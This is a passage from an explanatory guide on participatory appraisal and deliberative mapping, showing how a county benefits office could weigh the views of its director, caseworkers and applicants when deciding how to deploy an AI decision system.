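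Legal duties can explain other differences. The director may rank a data breach first because the law requires the office to protect personal data and report failures. A caseworker who rates the breach lower because it has never happened may be underestimating what it would involve. The law can also support the caseworker's view. If people who qualify have a legal right to benefits, the office can't accept a wrong denial just because preventing it would be expensive.

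These arguments are strongest when the benefits and harms fall on the same people, such as applicants who get faster decisions but more mistakes, and weaker when the organization benefits and outsiders are harmed. In Robodebt, the government got the savings while welfare recipients were given wrong debts. A director defending a low score should therefore be able to say who gains from accepting the harm, and by how much.

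## What can participatory appraisal show that officials miss?

A director who wants to know whether applicants find a wrong denial worse than a long delay could ask some of them. Officials in poor countries have long visited villages to learn about poverty, but short visits often mislead them about who is poor and why. In response, researchers and aid workers developed participatory appraisal, a family of methods in which local people map, rank and analyse their own situation. These methods can reveal problems that officials did not think to ask about. They rank who is poorest roughly as well as a government formula does. Their main weakness is that people may keep quiet in front of their neighbours about what matters most to them.

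### What visiting officials don't see

Robert Chambers, a researcher at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, calls short visits from the city "rural development tourism". *Poverty Unperceived* (Chambers, 2006) describes seven biases that distort what visitors learn. Chambers listed six of them in 1983 and added security later. The table pairs an example of each from the paper with an invented counterpart in the county benefits office.

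| Bias | Example from development work | Counterpart in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Visitors keep to good roads. In three Sri Lankan villages, 14% to 41% of households were poor, but hardly any of their houses were visible from a car. | The director visits the main office but not the branch with the longest queues. |
| Project | Two British members of parliament toured a milk collection centre in India and found a photo of their prime minister's visit. At a second centre they found a photo of another British minister. | The director watches the team that volunteered to test the AI system. |
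| Person | Visitors to a clinic meet its patients, but not people who are too sick, too poor or too far away to get there. | The director meets applicants who finished their claims. |
| Seasonal | Officials travel in the dry season, after the harvest. Hunger and illness are usually worst during the rains, when many roads are impassable. | The director visits in a quiet month. |
| Diplomatic | Senior officials avoid exposing the failures of programmes that junior officials run. | The director doesn't ask a supervisor about wrong denials in front of staff. |
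| Professional | In the same village, a hydrologist asks about the water table, an economist about wages and a doctor about hygiene. | The privacy officer asks about data and the IT manager about outages. |
| Security | When malaria broke out in part of Gujarat in 2003, the organizers of a visit sent World Bank staff to another area. | Managers avoid a branch where applicants have threatened staff. |

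The biases reinforce one another, so many officials may meet the same prosperous farmer on a project near the capital while none hears of a widow who goes hungry each rainy season in a remote village.

People who live and work nearby can have the same biases. In western Kenya, agricultural and home economics staff each surveyed a random sample of 100 households in the area where they worked. Afterwards, all of them thought the sample included too many poor households. One complained that only one of his households owned a cow of an improved breed, when the true rate was one in 200. A home economics worker had twice burst into tears at the poverty she found, and explained that "these people" did not come to her meetings.

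Another study of the area shows why the staff were surprised. They made 57% of their visits to the most progressive 10% of farmers, and 6% to the 47% who had not taken up new practices. On average, a farmer in the first group got about 45 times as many visits as one in the second. Caseworkers may have a similar blind spot, since they mostly get to know the applicants who reach the counter.

### From rapid to participatory appraisal

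Researchers developed rapid rural appraisal in the late 1970s and early 1980s as an alternative to short official visits and to large questionnaire surveys, which were expensive and often badly designed. A small team holds loosely structured interviews with villagers and checks what they say against other sources. Participatory rural appraisal grew out of this method and uses many of the same techniques. Chambers (1994), in *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)*, explains that outsiders using rapid appraisal collect information and take it away to analyse, whereas in participatory appraisal local people produce, analyse and keep the information themselves.

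By early 1994, participatory rural appraisal had spread to at least 40 countries in the global South. In *The use and abuse of participatory rural appraisal*, Cornwall and Pratt describe its "phenomenal popularity" in the 1990s, when donors were building participation into their own procedures.

Open questions can reveal problems that officials' own questions miss. In the Philippines, staff of an agricultural programme wrote a questionnaire around what they saw as priorities, and the answers pointed to declining soil fertility as farmers' most pressing problem. The programme spent two years on research based on the survey, but farmers did not adopt the results. In open interviews, farmers then explained that their biggest problem was a weed called cogon, which forced them to leave fields unused for long periods. This is only one case, and Chambers advocates the method. Still, a benefits office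 that asks applicants to rate a list of harms written by its own specialists could easily make the same mistake.

### How to run the main techniques

Participants usually work on the ground with stones, seeds and sticks. This lets people who can't read take part, and everyone can see the result and correct it.

To make a social map, villagers draw their paths and houses and put a card or some seeds on each house to show, for example, how many adults and children live there or whether anyone has a disability. To make a resource map, they draw the surrounding fields, water and forest. Some of the villagers who drew it then lead the outsiders on a transect walk, a route across the different kinds of land. At each stop the group notes the soil, crops, problems and possible remedies, and afterwards summarises them in a diagram of the route.

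To make a seasonal calendar, participants lay out 12 stones, one for each month. Under each stone they put seeds to show the number of rainy days and broken sticks to show the amount of rain. They add rows for work, food, debt, illness or migration, then look for months when several problems coincide.

In matrix scoring, people score several options on several criteria. Villagers choosing trees for a nursery might put the species in columns and their own criteria, such as firewood, fodder and speed of growth, in rows, then place between one and ten seeds in each cell. The facilitator asks for criteria before suggesting any, because the ones people name show what they value.

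In wealth ranking, the facilitator writes each household's name on a card. Informants, alone or in groups, sort the cards into as many piles as they like, from poorest to richest. To put the results on one scale, the facilitator divides each household's pile number by the number of piles used, then averages the scores. A household that one informant puts in pile 2 of 4 and another puts in pile 3 of 5 scores 0.5 and 0.6, so its average is 0.55. In 12 such exercises with 41 informants, the anthropologist Barbara Grandin found an average correlation of 0.77 between informants' rankings, where 1 would mean they ranked the households in the same order.

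In pairwise ranking, people compare items two at a time, which is easier than putting a long list in order. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four items need 6 comparisons and ten items need 45. Suppose nine applicants to the county office compare four problems and say which of each pair is worse. The table uses invented figures to show how many applicants judged the problem in the row worse than the one in the column.

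| | Wrong denial | Month's delay | Nobody answers the phone | Repeated requests for documents | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denial | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Month's delay | 4 | – | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Nobody answers the phone | 3 | 5 | – | 8 | 2 |
| Repeated requests for documents | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 0 |

Wrong denials rank first and unanswered calls second. But wrong denials beat delays by only 5 votes to 4, so the facilitator should ask the four why they think a delay is worse. They may say that a quick refusal at least lets them appeal or look for help elsewhere. The office would miss this if it recorded only the final ranking. Votes can also go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The group then has no single ranking, and the facilitator should record that instead of forcing one.

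Dupas, Fafchamps and Houeix (2026) show in *Aggregating Partial Rankings from Neighbors* that averaging people's ranks can also give the wrong order when they know about different items, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one person ranks six households from poorest (1) to richest (6), and another knows only the fifth and sixth and ranks them 1 and 2. The fifth household's average is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, which makes it look poorer than the fourth, which has a 4.

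Counting pairs avoids this, because nobody said that the fifth household was poorer than the fourth. Pairs can also be used to join separate lists. If one person ranks A below B and B below C, and another ranks C below D and D below E, then A must be below E, although nobody compared the two. But joining lists assumes that everyone has the same order in mind and reports it truthfully. That may be reasonable for wealth, but a caseworker and an applicant may disagree about which harm is worse, and joining their lists would hide the disagreement.

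### Sequence, facilitator and cross-checks

A full appraisal can take several days, and each technique builds on the one before. For example, the social map gives the facilitator a list of households for the wealth ranking. The facilitator then uses the ranking to form separate groups of richer and poorer people, who work out their own priorities before they meet to negotiate.

The facilitator starts each activity and then sits back, which practitioners call "handing over the stick". They should not lecture, interrupt or suggest answers. While the group works, the facilitator watches who draws, who corrects whom and who says nothing.

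Facilitators also compare the results of different groups, methods and places. In Nepal, two teams of outsiders heard conflicting accounts of the farming year from two groups of villagers. The next day the teams brought the villagers together and asked for help with the differences. The villagers debated them, explaining some and correcting others.

Disagreement between groups can itself be informative. In Bangladesh, groups of men and women ranked households' wealth very similarly, but their classifications of health matched in only about 40% of cases. Averaging the health classifications would have hidden this disagreement and the question it raises about what one group knew about illness that the other did not.

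Agreement between groups can also be misleading. In a Tamil Nadu village, four groups used different methods to count the population, and all arrived at 355. Chambers photographed the results and circulated the pictures. He admits that he only later thought to ask whether the groups had shared figures, though he believes they had not. He also admits that he might not have taken the photographs if the numbers had differed.

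### How accurate are local rankings?

Most of the good evidence concerns wealth ranking, because researchers can compare villagers' rankings with survey data. In 1992, a department of the Christian Medical College in Vellore, South India, surveyed 412 households and classified them by an index that included housing, caste, education, assets and income. Local men and women classified the same households by wealth ranking. The two classifications agreed for 62% of households. Senior researchers then checked about half of the disputed cases, with home visits, and judged the villagers right in 92% of them.

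The result is impressive, but it covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't show how accurate the villagers were overall. Chambers also doesn't say whether the senior researchers knew who had made each classification.

In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) ran a stronger test, a randomized trial in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. The government gave the poorest households a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage for a labourer. In a third of the neighbourhoods, officials chose the recipients with a formula that estimated each household's consumption from 49 indicators, such as the type of roof and whether the family owned a motorbike.

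In another third of the neighbourhoods, residents met to rank every household from poorest to richest. The facilitator hung up a string to represent that range, took the first two cards from a shuffled stack of household names, asked which household was better off, and attached both cards to the string. Residents then placed each new card by comparing it with those already there. In the remaining neighbourhoods, residents ranked the households and officials applied the formula to those ranked lowest.

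The researchers had surveyed a sample of households beforehand to measure their consumption. By that measure, the formula misclassified 30% of households and the residents about 33%. Both methods missed more than half of the poor households. Most of the residents' additional errors were about households near the poverty line, and the residents were about as good as the formula at finding the very poor. Checking the residents' lists with the formula didn't improve accuracy.

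The residents' errors came partly from a different idea of poverty. They considered a widow's household poorer than another household that consumed the same amount, and their rankings matched people's own assessments of their wealth better than the formula did. The meetings also drew 60% fewer complaints than the formula. A government that cares only about consumption should prefer the formula, but one that also wants people to accept the result has good reason to use the meetings.

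The residents were more accurate than the formula at the start of the meeting but became less accurate as it went on. Meetings lasted about 1.7 hours on average. A benefits office should therefore keep the list of harms short and shuffle the order for each group, so that the same harm doesn't always come last.

Local rankings have had mixed results in other studies too. In *Targeting Ultra Poor Households in Honduras and Peru*, Karlan and Thuysbaert found that wealth ranking followed by a household survey performed about as well as two simpler formulas, and concluded that the choice of method should depend on cost.

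*Perceived Need and Measured Well-Being* (Ranucci, Abay and Tiberti, 2025) compares three rankings of about 20 households per village in Ethiopia, made by the households themselves, their peers and six community leaders. None matched measured consumption and assets well. The leaders were slightly more accurate than the peers, and the peers were more accurate than households ranking themselves, so people in lower positions did not judge need more accurately. Combining all three rankings worked best, which supports asking people in several positions.

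Local knowledge also has limits in big cities. In Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, Dupas and colleagues asked residents of poor neighbourhoods to rank 14 households. Many of these neighbourhoods had more than 200 households, and most residents knew few of the people around them. Even the method of joining pairs often failed to produce a complete order.

All these studies asked people to compare households on a question the researchers had chosen, so they test valuation and don't show whether local people would identify harms that officials leave out. The evidence that they would comes mostly from individual cases, such as the one from the Philippines.

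### Who speaks at a public meeting?

In *Authority, Gender and Knowledge* (1994), the anthropologist David Mosse challenged the idea that participatory appraisals reveal what "the community" thinks. He drew on his work as a consultant to a farming project that held its first appraisals in 1992 in a poor tribal region of western India. Project staff considered the sessions informal because everyone sat on the ground, but for villagers, a meeting in a school with important visitors who wrote everything down was a formal public event.

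Mosse argues that people at participatory appraisals tend to present an official view of the village, and that powerful people can present their own interests as everyone's. In one session, the elected village head's wish to get the contract for a school building appeared as the community's need for education. Staff recognised that case, but Mosse reports that many priorities from the first appraisals turned out to be those of dominant families, which nobody could detect at the time.

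Very few women took part. The project held the appraisals when women were busy weeding, and in public places from which custom largely excluded them. Some who came got bored with the exercises and began to sing instead. The diagrams may also have left things out. Mosse cites a group of women in Sierra Leone who were asked to draw the improvements they wanted and replied that "the changes we need cannot be drawn". They meant problems such as overwork and violence from their husbands.

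Villagers also chose what to mention based on what they thought the visitors could deliver. The project collected a lot of information on crops and soils, but nothing on people's use of government land without permission or on their relations with the police and the forest department, although these were known to be major issues in the area. Staff could also change the meaning of what people did say. Villagers complained that their houses collapsed because they no longer had enough wood for the walls. The team summarised this as a problem with traditional housing, which implied that people wanted cement.

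In a village in Madhya Pradesh, people refused to cooperate with the appraisal team, which left after a day. Many villagers in the region feared that outsiders would take their land, and one woman predicted that "tomorrow you will be sitting on our heads". Participatory methods do not create trust by themselves, and a friendly manner may make people more suspicious.

Mosse describes the early stage of one project and accepts that poor design and training contributed to the problems. He did not intend a general verdict on the method. In *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, other critics went further, arguing that participation can override legitimate ways of making decisions, that group discussion can strengthen people who are already powerful, and that enthusiasm for participatory methods can push out better ones. An organization can also use a workshop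 as cover for a decision it has already made.

Chambers himself recognised this danger in *Paradigm Shifts and the Practice of Participatory Research and Development* (1994). He distinguished between participation as a label that makes a project look good, as a way to get local people to contribute labour and resources, and as a process that gives them control. *The Devil's in the Theory*, a critique of his work, argues that his focus on practice leaves out politics. On this view, better behaviour by facilitators and local elites doesn't settle who has legitimate power to decide.

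One reply is to change the method. Mosse recommended small neighbourhood groups, sessions with women in their homes or fields, and delaying any public decision about priorities until staff know the different parts of the community. Separate groups for women and poorer people were already common by then. They give people a safer place to speak, but the groups' results still have to come together somewhere, and the stronger group can win at that point. (Deliberative mapping addresses this by having panels of citizens and specialists appraise the same options without merging their judgments.)

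The Indonesian trial suggests that powerful people do not always dominate participatory appraisal. In half of the meetings, Alatas and colleagues had the neighbourhood head invite no more than seven people, mainly local leaders. Their lists were as accurate as those from open meetings, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to get the money through the community meetings than under the formula. But these leaders had to answer one fixed question about every household, and only a small payment was at stake, whereas Mosse's villagers were deciding what to ask a new project for. Powerful people may therefore have more influence over which problems a group raises than over how it ranks a fixed list, so an organization should guard most carefully against their influence when people are identifying problems.

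Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan gave another reply, a political one, in *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?* (2004). They argued that participation can change people's situation when it is part of a wider effort to secure their rights as citizens. A few days of mapping can't do this alone. For applicants at the benefits office, the right to appeal a denial and see the reasons for it would matter more than an invitation to a workshop.

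### What carries over to a workplace

Several techniques need little adaptation. Applicants can map the path of a claim from form to decision and appeal, as villagers would map their village, and mark where they waited or nearly gave up. For a transect walk, the director can follow one claim through every step, sit with the caseworker who handles it and call the phone line as an applicant would. A calendar can show when applications peak, when staff are away and when rent is due. If all three coincide, caseworkers may check the AI system's recommendations least when a mistake does the most damage.

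Rankings carry over less easily. Chambers found that local people's rankings tend to agree under four conditions:

- The information is common knowledge.
- People share and understand the criteria.
- They care intensely about the subject.
- They see no advantage in giving a false answer.

Caseworkers in one unit probably meet the first three when they discuss their workload. Applicants, like many residents in Abidjan, mostly don't know one another, so each can describe their own claim but not check anyone else's. Neither group sees patterns across thousands of cases, so the office still has to test the system's decisions for bias.

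The fourth condition is the hardest to meet at work. The farmers in Mosse's villages also had reasons to be careful, but the visiting team did not employ them. A manager who recognises a caseworker's opinion can later deny them a promotion or dismiss them. Leaving names off a chart may not protect them. If a unit of six reports that "two of us approve denials without reading them on Fridays", their supervisor can probably work out which two.

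The office could hire an outside facilitator, keep managers out of the room, mix caseworkers from several units and collect votes on folded slips. But nobody can question the writer of an anonymous slip, and the public chart works partly because others can point out mistakes. An open chart is probably fine for workload or phone queues, where staff risk little by disagreeing. Slips or private interviews are better for complaints about pressure from a supervisor, and the facilitator can then look for other evidence without revealing who complained.

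Applicants need protection too, because the office controls their income. Someone with a pending claim may not criticise the system in front of the caseworker handling that claim. The office should therefore hold these sessions elsewhere, for example at a community centre, with a facilitator who has no access to the claims.

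## How does deliberative mapping compare judgments made from different positions?

Participatory appraisal can show how a group of applicants ranks its problems, but the county office also has to decide what to do about the AI system, and its director, caseworkers and applicants may prefer different options. Deliberative mapping is a method for comparing such preferences. Specialists and members of the public follow the same steps to appraise the same options in parallel, then meet and revise their judgments. The organizers report where people disagree and why, instead of combining everyone's scores into one.

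Researchers at University College London, the University of Sussex and the Policy Studies Institute developed deliberative mapping in the early 2000s while studying the shortage of donor kidneys in Britain. In *Deliberative mapping*, Burgess, Stirling and colleagues (2007) call it a symmetrical process because specialists and citizens start from the same description of the problem, do the same work and can question each other.

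### How the method works

The scoring comes from an older technique, multicriteria mapping, in which an interviewer takes one person at a time through a decision. The *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) allows about two to three hours for each interview.

Before the interviews, the organizers phrase the problem as a question that people with different views would all accept as fair. In the county office, "How should we introduce the AI system?" wouldn't meet this standard, because it rules out not introducing it. Someone who doesn't want the system could still answer "How should we decide applications quickly and correctly?"

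The organizers then write a short list of core options, which everyone has to appraise so that the results are comparable. Coburn and colleagues suggest no more than six when participants are not specialists. Participants can also add their own options. For example, a caseworker might propose using the AI only to approve applications, never to deny them.

Each person then chooses the criteria for judging the options. The software lets organizers supply a starting list, but Coburn and colleagues advise against it because it could steer people's answers. This is probably the most useful advice in the manual for an AI risk assessment, because it allows criteria that nobody at the top thought of.

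Scoring takes the longest, at 60 to 90 minutes. The person gives every option two scores on each criterion, one under optimistic assumptions and one under pessimistic ones, and explains what would make the scores differ. The interviewer writes down these explanations, which Coburn and colleagues consider at least as important as the scores.

Finally, the person weights the criteria by importance, and the software displays a ranking of the options. Anyone who finds the ranking odd can change an earlier answer. This lets people correct mistakes, but it also lets someone with a favourite option adjust the scores until it ranks first, so the interviewer asks for a reason for each change.

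Some people will not accept any trade-off on a particular point. For example, an applicant may feel that no office should deny a claim unless a person has read it, however fast the alternative. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of ways to combine indicators, explains that participants in multicriteria mapping can set thresholds for such points. An option that falls below a participant's threshold drops out of that person's appraisal, however well it scores on other criteria.

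In deliberative mapping, specialists do all this in individual interviews, and citizens do it in small panels. A user guide from the Deliberative Mapping project (2004) sets out six panel sessions and one joint workshop.

| Stage | What the citizens do |
|---|---|
| Session 1 | Talk about why they joined and what they already know, and receive information about the problem |
| Session 2 | Discuss the options, add others and agree on what each one means |
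| Session 3 | Negotiate a shared set of criteria |
| Session 4 | Put provisional scores on posters and choose questions for the specialists |
| Joint workshop | Question the specialists, in an open forum in the morning and individually in the afternoon |
| Session 5 | Discuss the workshop, revise their scores and divide 100 points among the criteria |
| Session 6 | Review the results and the process |

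Panel members agree on criteria together but score and weight the options individually. An unusual score therefore stays visible on the poster, and the facilitator can ask about it. According to STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, the specialists have a second interview after the workshop, so they can reconsider too.

The final map shows how well each option does for each person or group, as a range from the pessimistic to the optimistic total. Coburn and colleagues attribute a wide range to uncertainty when one person's pessimistic and optimistic scores are far apart, and to ambiguity when different people's scores are far apart. Better data may reduce the uncertainty, but ambiguity can remain even if everyone is sure of their own view.

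### The benefits office's choice, step by step

Multicriteria mapping ranks the options with a weighted sum:

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of option i on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The software multiplies each of an option's scores by the weight of the criterion and adds up the results to get the option's total, rᵢ. Coburn and colleagues call this total a "rank", but a higher number is better. The weights add up to 1, so someone who gives speed 60 of the 100 points gives it a weight of 0.6.

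Suppose the county office compares three options on three criteria: speed, few wrong denials, and access, meaning how easily applicants can reach a person and finish a claim. The scores are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Option | Speed | Few wrong denials | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| AI with caseworker review | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| No AI | 20 | 60 | 80 |

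The director cares most about speed and weights the three criteria 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Full automation then gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 54 + 12 + 3 = 69. The next table shows the same calculation for every option, and for a caseworker and an applicant who accept the scores but choose different weights.

| Person | Weights (speed, few wrong denials, access) | Full automation | AI with caseworker review | No AI |
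|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 69 | 63 | 38 |
| Caseworker | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 47 | 65 | 58 |
| Applicant | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 39 | 63 | 68 |

Each of the three has a different favourite. They all used the same scores, so they disagree only because of their weights, which reflect each person's stakes and values.

Suppose the caseworker explains that 40 is an optimistic score for full automation on wrong denials. That score may be right for applicants with one steady job, but the system often misreads the income of people whose hours change every week. If many of those people apply, the caseworker would give automation only 10.

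If the director accepts this, automation's total under the director's own weights falls to 54 + 3 + 3 = 60, below the 63 for AI with caseworker review. The director still cares twice as much about speed as about wrong denials, but now prefers AI with caseworker review because of something the caseworker knew.

The office can also work out how easily the director's ranking changes. Automation loses its lead if its score falls below 20 for wrong denials or below 80 for speed, or if the director moves more than 10 of the 100 points of weight from speed to wrong denials. A ranking this sensitive is a reason to check the facts before buying anything, for example by having caseworkers recheck a sample of the system's denials in a trial run.

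Averaging the three original totals would have put AI with caseworker review first with about 64, followed by no AI with 55 and automation with 52. AI with caseworker review may be the best choice, but the office couldn't see from the average that the director and the applicant each preferred another option, or that the director's preference depended on a doubtful score.

### How exact are the totals?

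The example uses the raw scores, whereas the multicriteria mapping software first rescales them. On each criterion, it turns the lowest score given to any option into 0 and the highest into 1, and places the others in between:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The scores on wrong denials therefore change from 40 to 0 for automation, from 60 to 0.67 for no AI, and from 70 to 1 for AI with caseworker review. If the director keeps the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the totals (multiplied by 100) are 60 for automation, 30 for no AI and 70 for AI with caseworker review. The director's favourite has changed although the original scores and weights are the same.

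This happens because rescaling changes what a weight means. The options differ by 70 points on speed but only 30 on wrong denials, so the gap on wrong denials has a small effect when raw scores are used. After rescaling, both gaps count as a full gap from worst to best. The director should therefore base the weights on how much the difference between the slowest and fastest options matters, compared with the difference between the options with the most and fewest wrong denials. To keep the trade-offs of the first calculation, the director would have to give speed about 75 points, wrong denials 16 and access 9. Automation would then lead again, by 75 to 64.

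Neither calculation is wrong, but a director who doesn't know which one the software uses could easily end up with a ranking they disagree with. The interviewer should explain what the weights mean, then ask the director whether the ranking makes sense.

Coburn and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as more reliable than they are. They think the method can show how a choice looks under different assumptions but can't identify the best option. They add that theorists of rational choice have found no single correct way to combine the preferences of people with different values. An organization can still calculate a joint total, but it has to decide whose views to include and whether to count them equally.

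### The kidney trial

The researchers first tried deliberative mapping on the "kidney gap", the large shortage of donated kidneys for people in Britain who need a transplant. According to *Challenging the 'view from nowhere'* (Davies and Burgess, 2004), 17 specialists and 34 citizens took part. The specialists included doctors, a health economist, a philosopher, managers from companies developing new treatments, an animal welfare campaigner and a transplant patient. The citizens came from the London borough of Camden and met in four panels of eight to ten people for an hour and a half every two weeks between April and July 2002.

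The researchers ran four separate panels, one each for middle-class women, middle-class men, women of lower socio-economic status, and men of lower socio-economic status. They hoped people would speak more freely among others like themselves, which is also why participatory appraisal uses separate groups.

Everyone appraised six core options: transplanting animal organs, stem-cell research, an opt-out donor scheme, encouraging living donors, improving existing transplant services, and preventing kidney disease. Participants could also consider four others, including better kidney machines and accepting death or palliative care. Specialists could add as many more as they liked.

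Citizens and specialists sometimes judged the options by different standards. The biotechnology specialists mostly answered questions about whether their methods would work. Citizens also wanted to know whether the public would accept them and whether they would arrive in time to help current patients. One panel member complained that the specialists would "drag you into their terms of reference" whatever the question.

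Twelve of the specialists met the citizens at the workshop in June 2002, between the panels' fourth and fifth sessions. Many citizens' scores changed greatly as a result. Citizens became more favourable to prevention and to giving hospital administrators a bigger role in organ donation. They also marked down the high-technology options after doctors were cautious about how well these would work and how soon they would be available. Many members of the middle-class women's panel rejected those options completely.

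Burgess and colleagues conclude that the method can record both agreement and disagreement in a way that others can check, and the trial gives good reason to believe this. But the trial can't show whether the appraisals led to a better decision, because it didn't compare the method with a conventional expert committee, and it is hard to say which of the six options was right.

### When citizens questioned the experts

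The change in citizens' scores could mean that they learned something, or that they deferred to people in authority. Davies and Burgess looked into this by analysing what the panels said after the workshop about the specialists.

Citizens trusted the doctors and health officials most. They liked that these specialists listened, and valued their practical experience of hospitals and patients. Davies and Burgess think it also helped that two of them looked like the public's idea of a kindly, middle-aged, white, male doctor. The companies' specialists seemed sincere and knowledgeable, but too absorbed in their research to think about what patients needed. A specialist in complementary medicine convinced the fewest people, and failed to convince even some who had expected to agree with him. He put off several men in the middle-class panel by dismissing conventional medicine altogether.

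Judging experts by how they treat others is sensible for people who can't check the facts themselves. A specialist who ignores colleagues' objections may well be hiding a weak case. But experts can be right or wrong whatever their manner. In the county office, a likeable vendor could also win over caseworkers, so the facilitator should ask everyone who changes a score what they learned. An answer like "he was very pleasant" gives others nothing to check, unlike "the doctors said it would take too long."

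The men's and women's panels wanted different things from the workshop. Many of the men came to learn and wanted more time with the experts. They also had more confidence in regulation, and one felt a little better about the drug companies after hearing about the rules they follow. Many of the women had expected an exchange. They thought their experience as patients and relatives gave them knowledge the specialists lacked, and were frustrated at how little of the day was left to share it. One woman felt that much of the listening was "paying lip service", and another wanted to be "telling the professionals what we think".

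The workshop's design probably contributed to the frustration. In the user guide, each panel presents questions and the specialists respond, so information mostly flows from specialists to citizens. In an office that wants to find harms its director can't see, caseworkers or applicants should instead present what they have noticed, and the director should ask the questions.

Panel members with lower socio-economic status were also less able to challenge specialists directly, and worried more about being patronised or left out. One man in this group found that the talks had answered half of his questions, and then became unsure about asking the rest. He wanted to know the subject better so he could chat with the experts more easily.

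These patterns come from only two panels of each sex and two of each class. Davies and Burgess don't claim that men and women always differ in this way, and they suggest that another mix of people might have behaved differently. Still, the women preferred separate panels because they thought they would have been inhibited in mixed ones, while the men were keener to mix. If an organization asked everyone to vote on the format, the people who least need protection could outvote those who need it most.

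Davies and Burgess followed the citizens, so their study can't show whether any specialist changed a score after listening to the citizens. A deployer would want to know this, since the caseworkers' knowledge makes a difference only if it can change the director's judgment.

### The radioactive waste trial

The second trial concerned what Britain should do with its existing radioactive waste, a problem with much stronger political interests. In 2004 the government's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) was looking for ways to involve the public. *Results from a Multi-Criteria Mapping Exercise with Members of CoRWM* (Burgess, Clark and colleagues, 2004) reported to the committee in April on a mapping exercise with its members. *Citizens and specialists deliberate options for managing the UK's legacy* (Burgess, Chilvers and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial of the full method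 with citizens and specialists in June and July.

Two of the researchers, Chilvers and Burgess (2008), later criticized the process in *Power relations*. They found that the way people framed the problem had narrowed the range of views and pushed aside some kinds of knowledge and expression. This happened in the sessions, in the politics of how the committee designed its procedures, and through wider disputes about energy and environmental risk. They warn that such exercises may damage public trust if the organizers, especially those with vested interests, don't acknowledge the influence of framing. The criticism deserves to be taken seriously because researchers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own trial.

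Letting participants add options and criteria reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still chooses the question, the core options and the information participants receive. For example, a citizen might object to any solution for nuclear waste because it would make new nuclear power stations easier to justify, but a question about where to put existing waste leaves little room for that concern.

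A small change in framing can also affect the numbers. Suppose the county office had left access off its list of criteria. The caseworker's remaining weights, 0.2 for speed and 0.5 for wrong denials, would become about 0.29 and 0.71 so that they still add up to 1. The raw totals would then be about 54 for automation, 67 for AI with caseworker review and 49 for no AI. The no-AI option would fall to last place from second, where it had been 11 points ahead of automation. The director could not tell from the result that a criterion was missing.

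### Has anyone used it on AI?

Researchers have applied multicriteria mapping to many contested technologies and policies. The University of Sussex's publication list, *Multicriteria Mapping*, includes studies of genetically modified crops, nanotechnology, obesity policy, hydrogen energy and farming in Kenya. One study used deliberative mapping to compare geoengineering with other ways of tackling climate change. None of the studies on the list is about AI, so the evidence that the method would work for an AI system is indirect. AI does share some features with these subjects, such as uncertain effects and disagreement about which effects matter.

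*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used some similar methods to study Avola, an algorithmic system listed in a public register of algorithms. Researchers held separate three-hour workshops for people directly involved with the system and people indirectly involved. After a 20-minute introduction, both groups annotated the same draft map of the system's parts, and the researchers used the results in a safety analysis. As in deliberative mapping, the groups worked separately on the same material, but their task was to describe one system rather than weigh it against alternatives.

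*Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes a procedure for policymakers responding to AI systems. Participants would receive a technical and a plain-language summary, agree on definitions, and keep an argument log, a structured record of arguments, judgments and counter-judgments. An office could attach this log to its risk register. Readers could then see that the caseworker scored automation at 10 because of applicants with irregular hours, and check whether a later version of the system had fixed the problem.

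Using AI to simulate the participants would be much cheaper. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a workshop in which one AI system plays ten stakeholders who compare possible future pathways. The simulated stakeholders agree on a score for each pathway and apply their own weights, and the system averages the totals.

This could be a quick way to see how much a ranking depends on the weights. But because the simulated stakeholders share one set of scores, the process can't reproduce the most important part of the county office's example, when a caseworker contributed a score that the director didn't have. An AI system could perhaps infer that irregular hours cause problems, but it wouldn't have information on how many of the county's applicants have them or what happens when those applicants call.

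### What a deployer would have to change

The most obvious obstacle is the time and labor required. In the kidney trial, each citizen attended nine hours of evening sessions and a day-long workshop. For 34 people, the evenings add up to 306 hours of their time, not counting the specialists' interviews, the facilitators' work or the transcription and analysis of every discussion. The whole process took a year and a half, according to STEPS Centre. Involve's *Deliberative Mapping*, a guide to the method, gives about 40 citizens and 20 experts as typical numbers, and adds that few people have practical experience of running the process.

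A benefits office could not run a full deliberative mapping exercise for every piece of software, but it could use the multicriteria mapping interviews alone. Interviewing the director, two supervisors, three caseworkers and two applicants would take roughly 15 to 25 hours in total, plus preparation and analysis. Without group discussion, the office would miss some things, such as a panel member's question that nobody else had considered. It would still learn which criteria each person uses, and whether people disagree because they score the options differently or because they weight the criteria differently.

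Eight interviewees, or even 34 citizens, are too few to show how common a view is. Coburn and colleagues say the aim is to cover the range of relevant views, not to draw a representative sample. If two of three caseworkers give automation a very low score, the office shouldn't conclude that two-thirds of its caseworkers agree. It should look at their reasons and then count something, such as applicants with irregular hours.

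The method also doesn't guarantee that the people most affected take part. The kidney trial recruited its citizens from the general public and included the transplant patient among the specialists. STEPS Centre says deliberative mapping seeks the views of ordinary citizens, not only people with a direct link to the issue, and that organizers could add more groups. A panel of county residents would include people who pay for the benefits and may never apply for them. Their views on how the office should spend its money are relevant, but they are unlikely to know what happens after a denial. The office would need a separate panel of applicants, or could interview applicants as specialists in making a claim.

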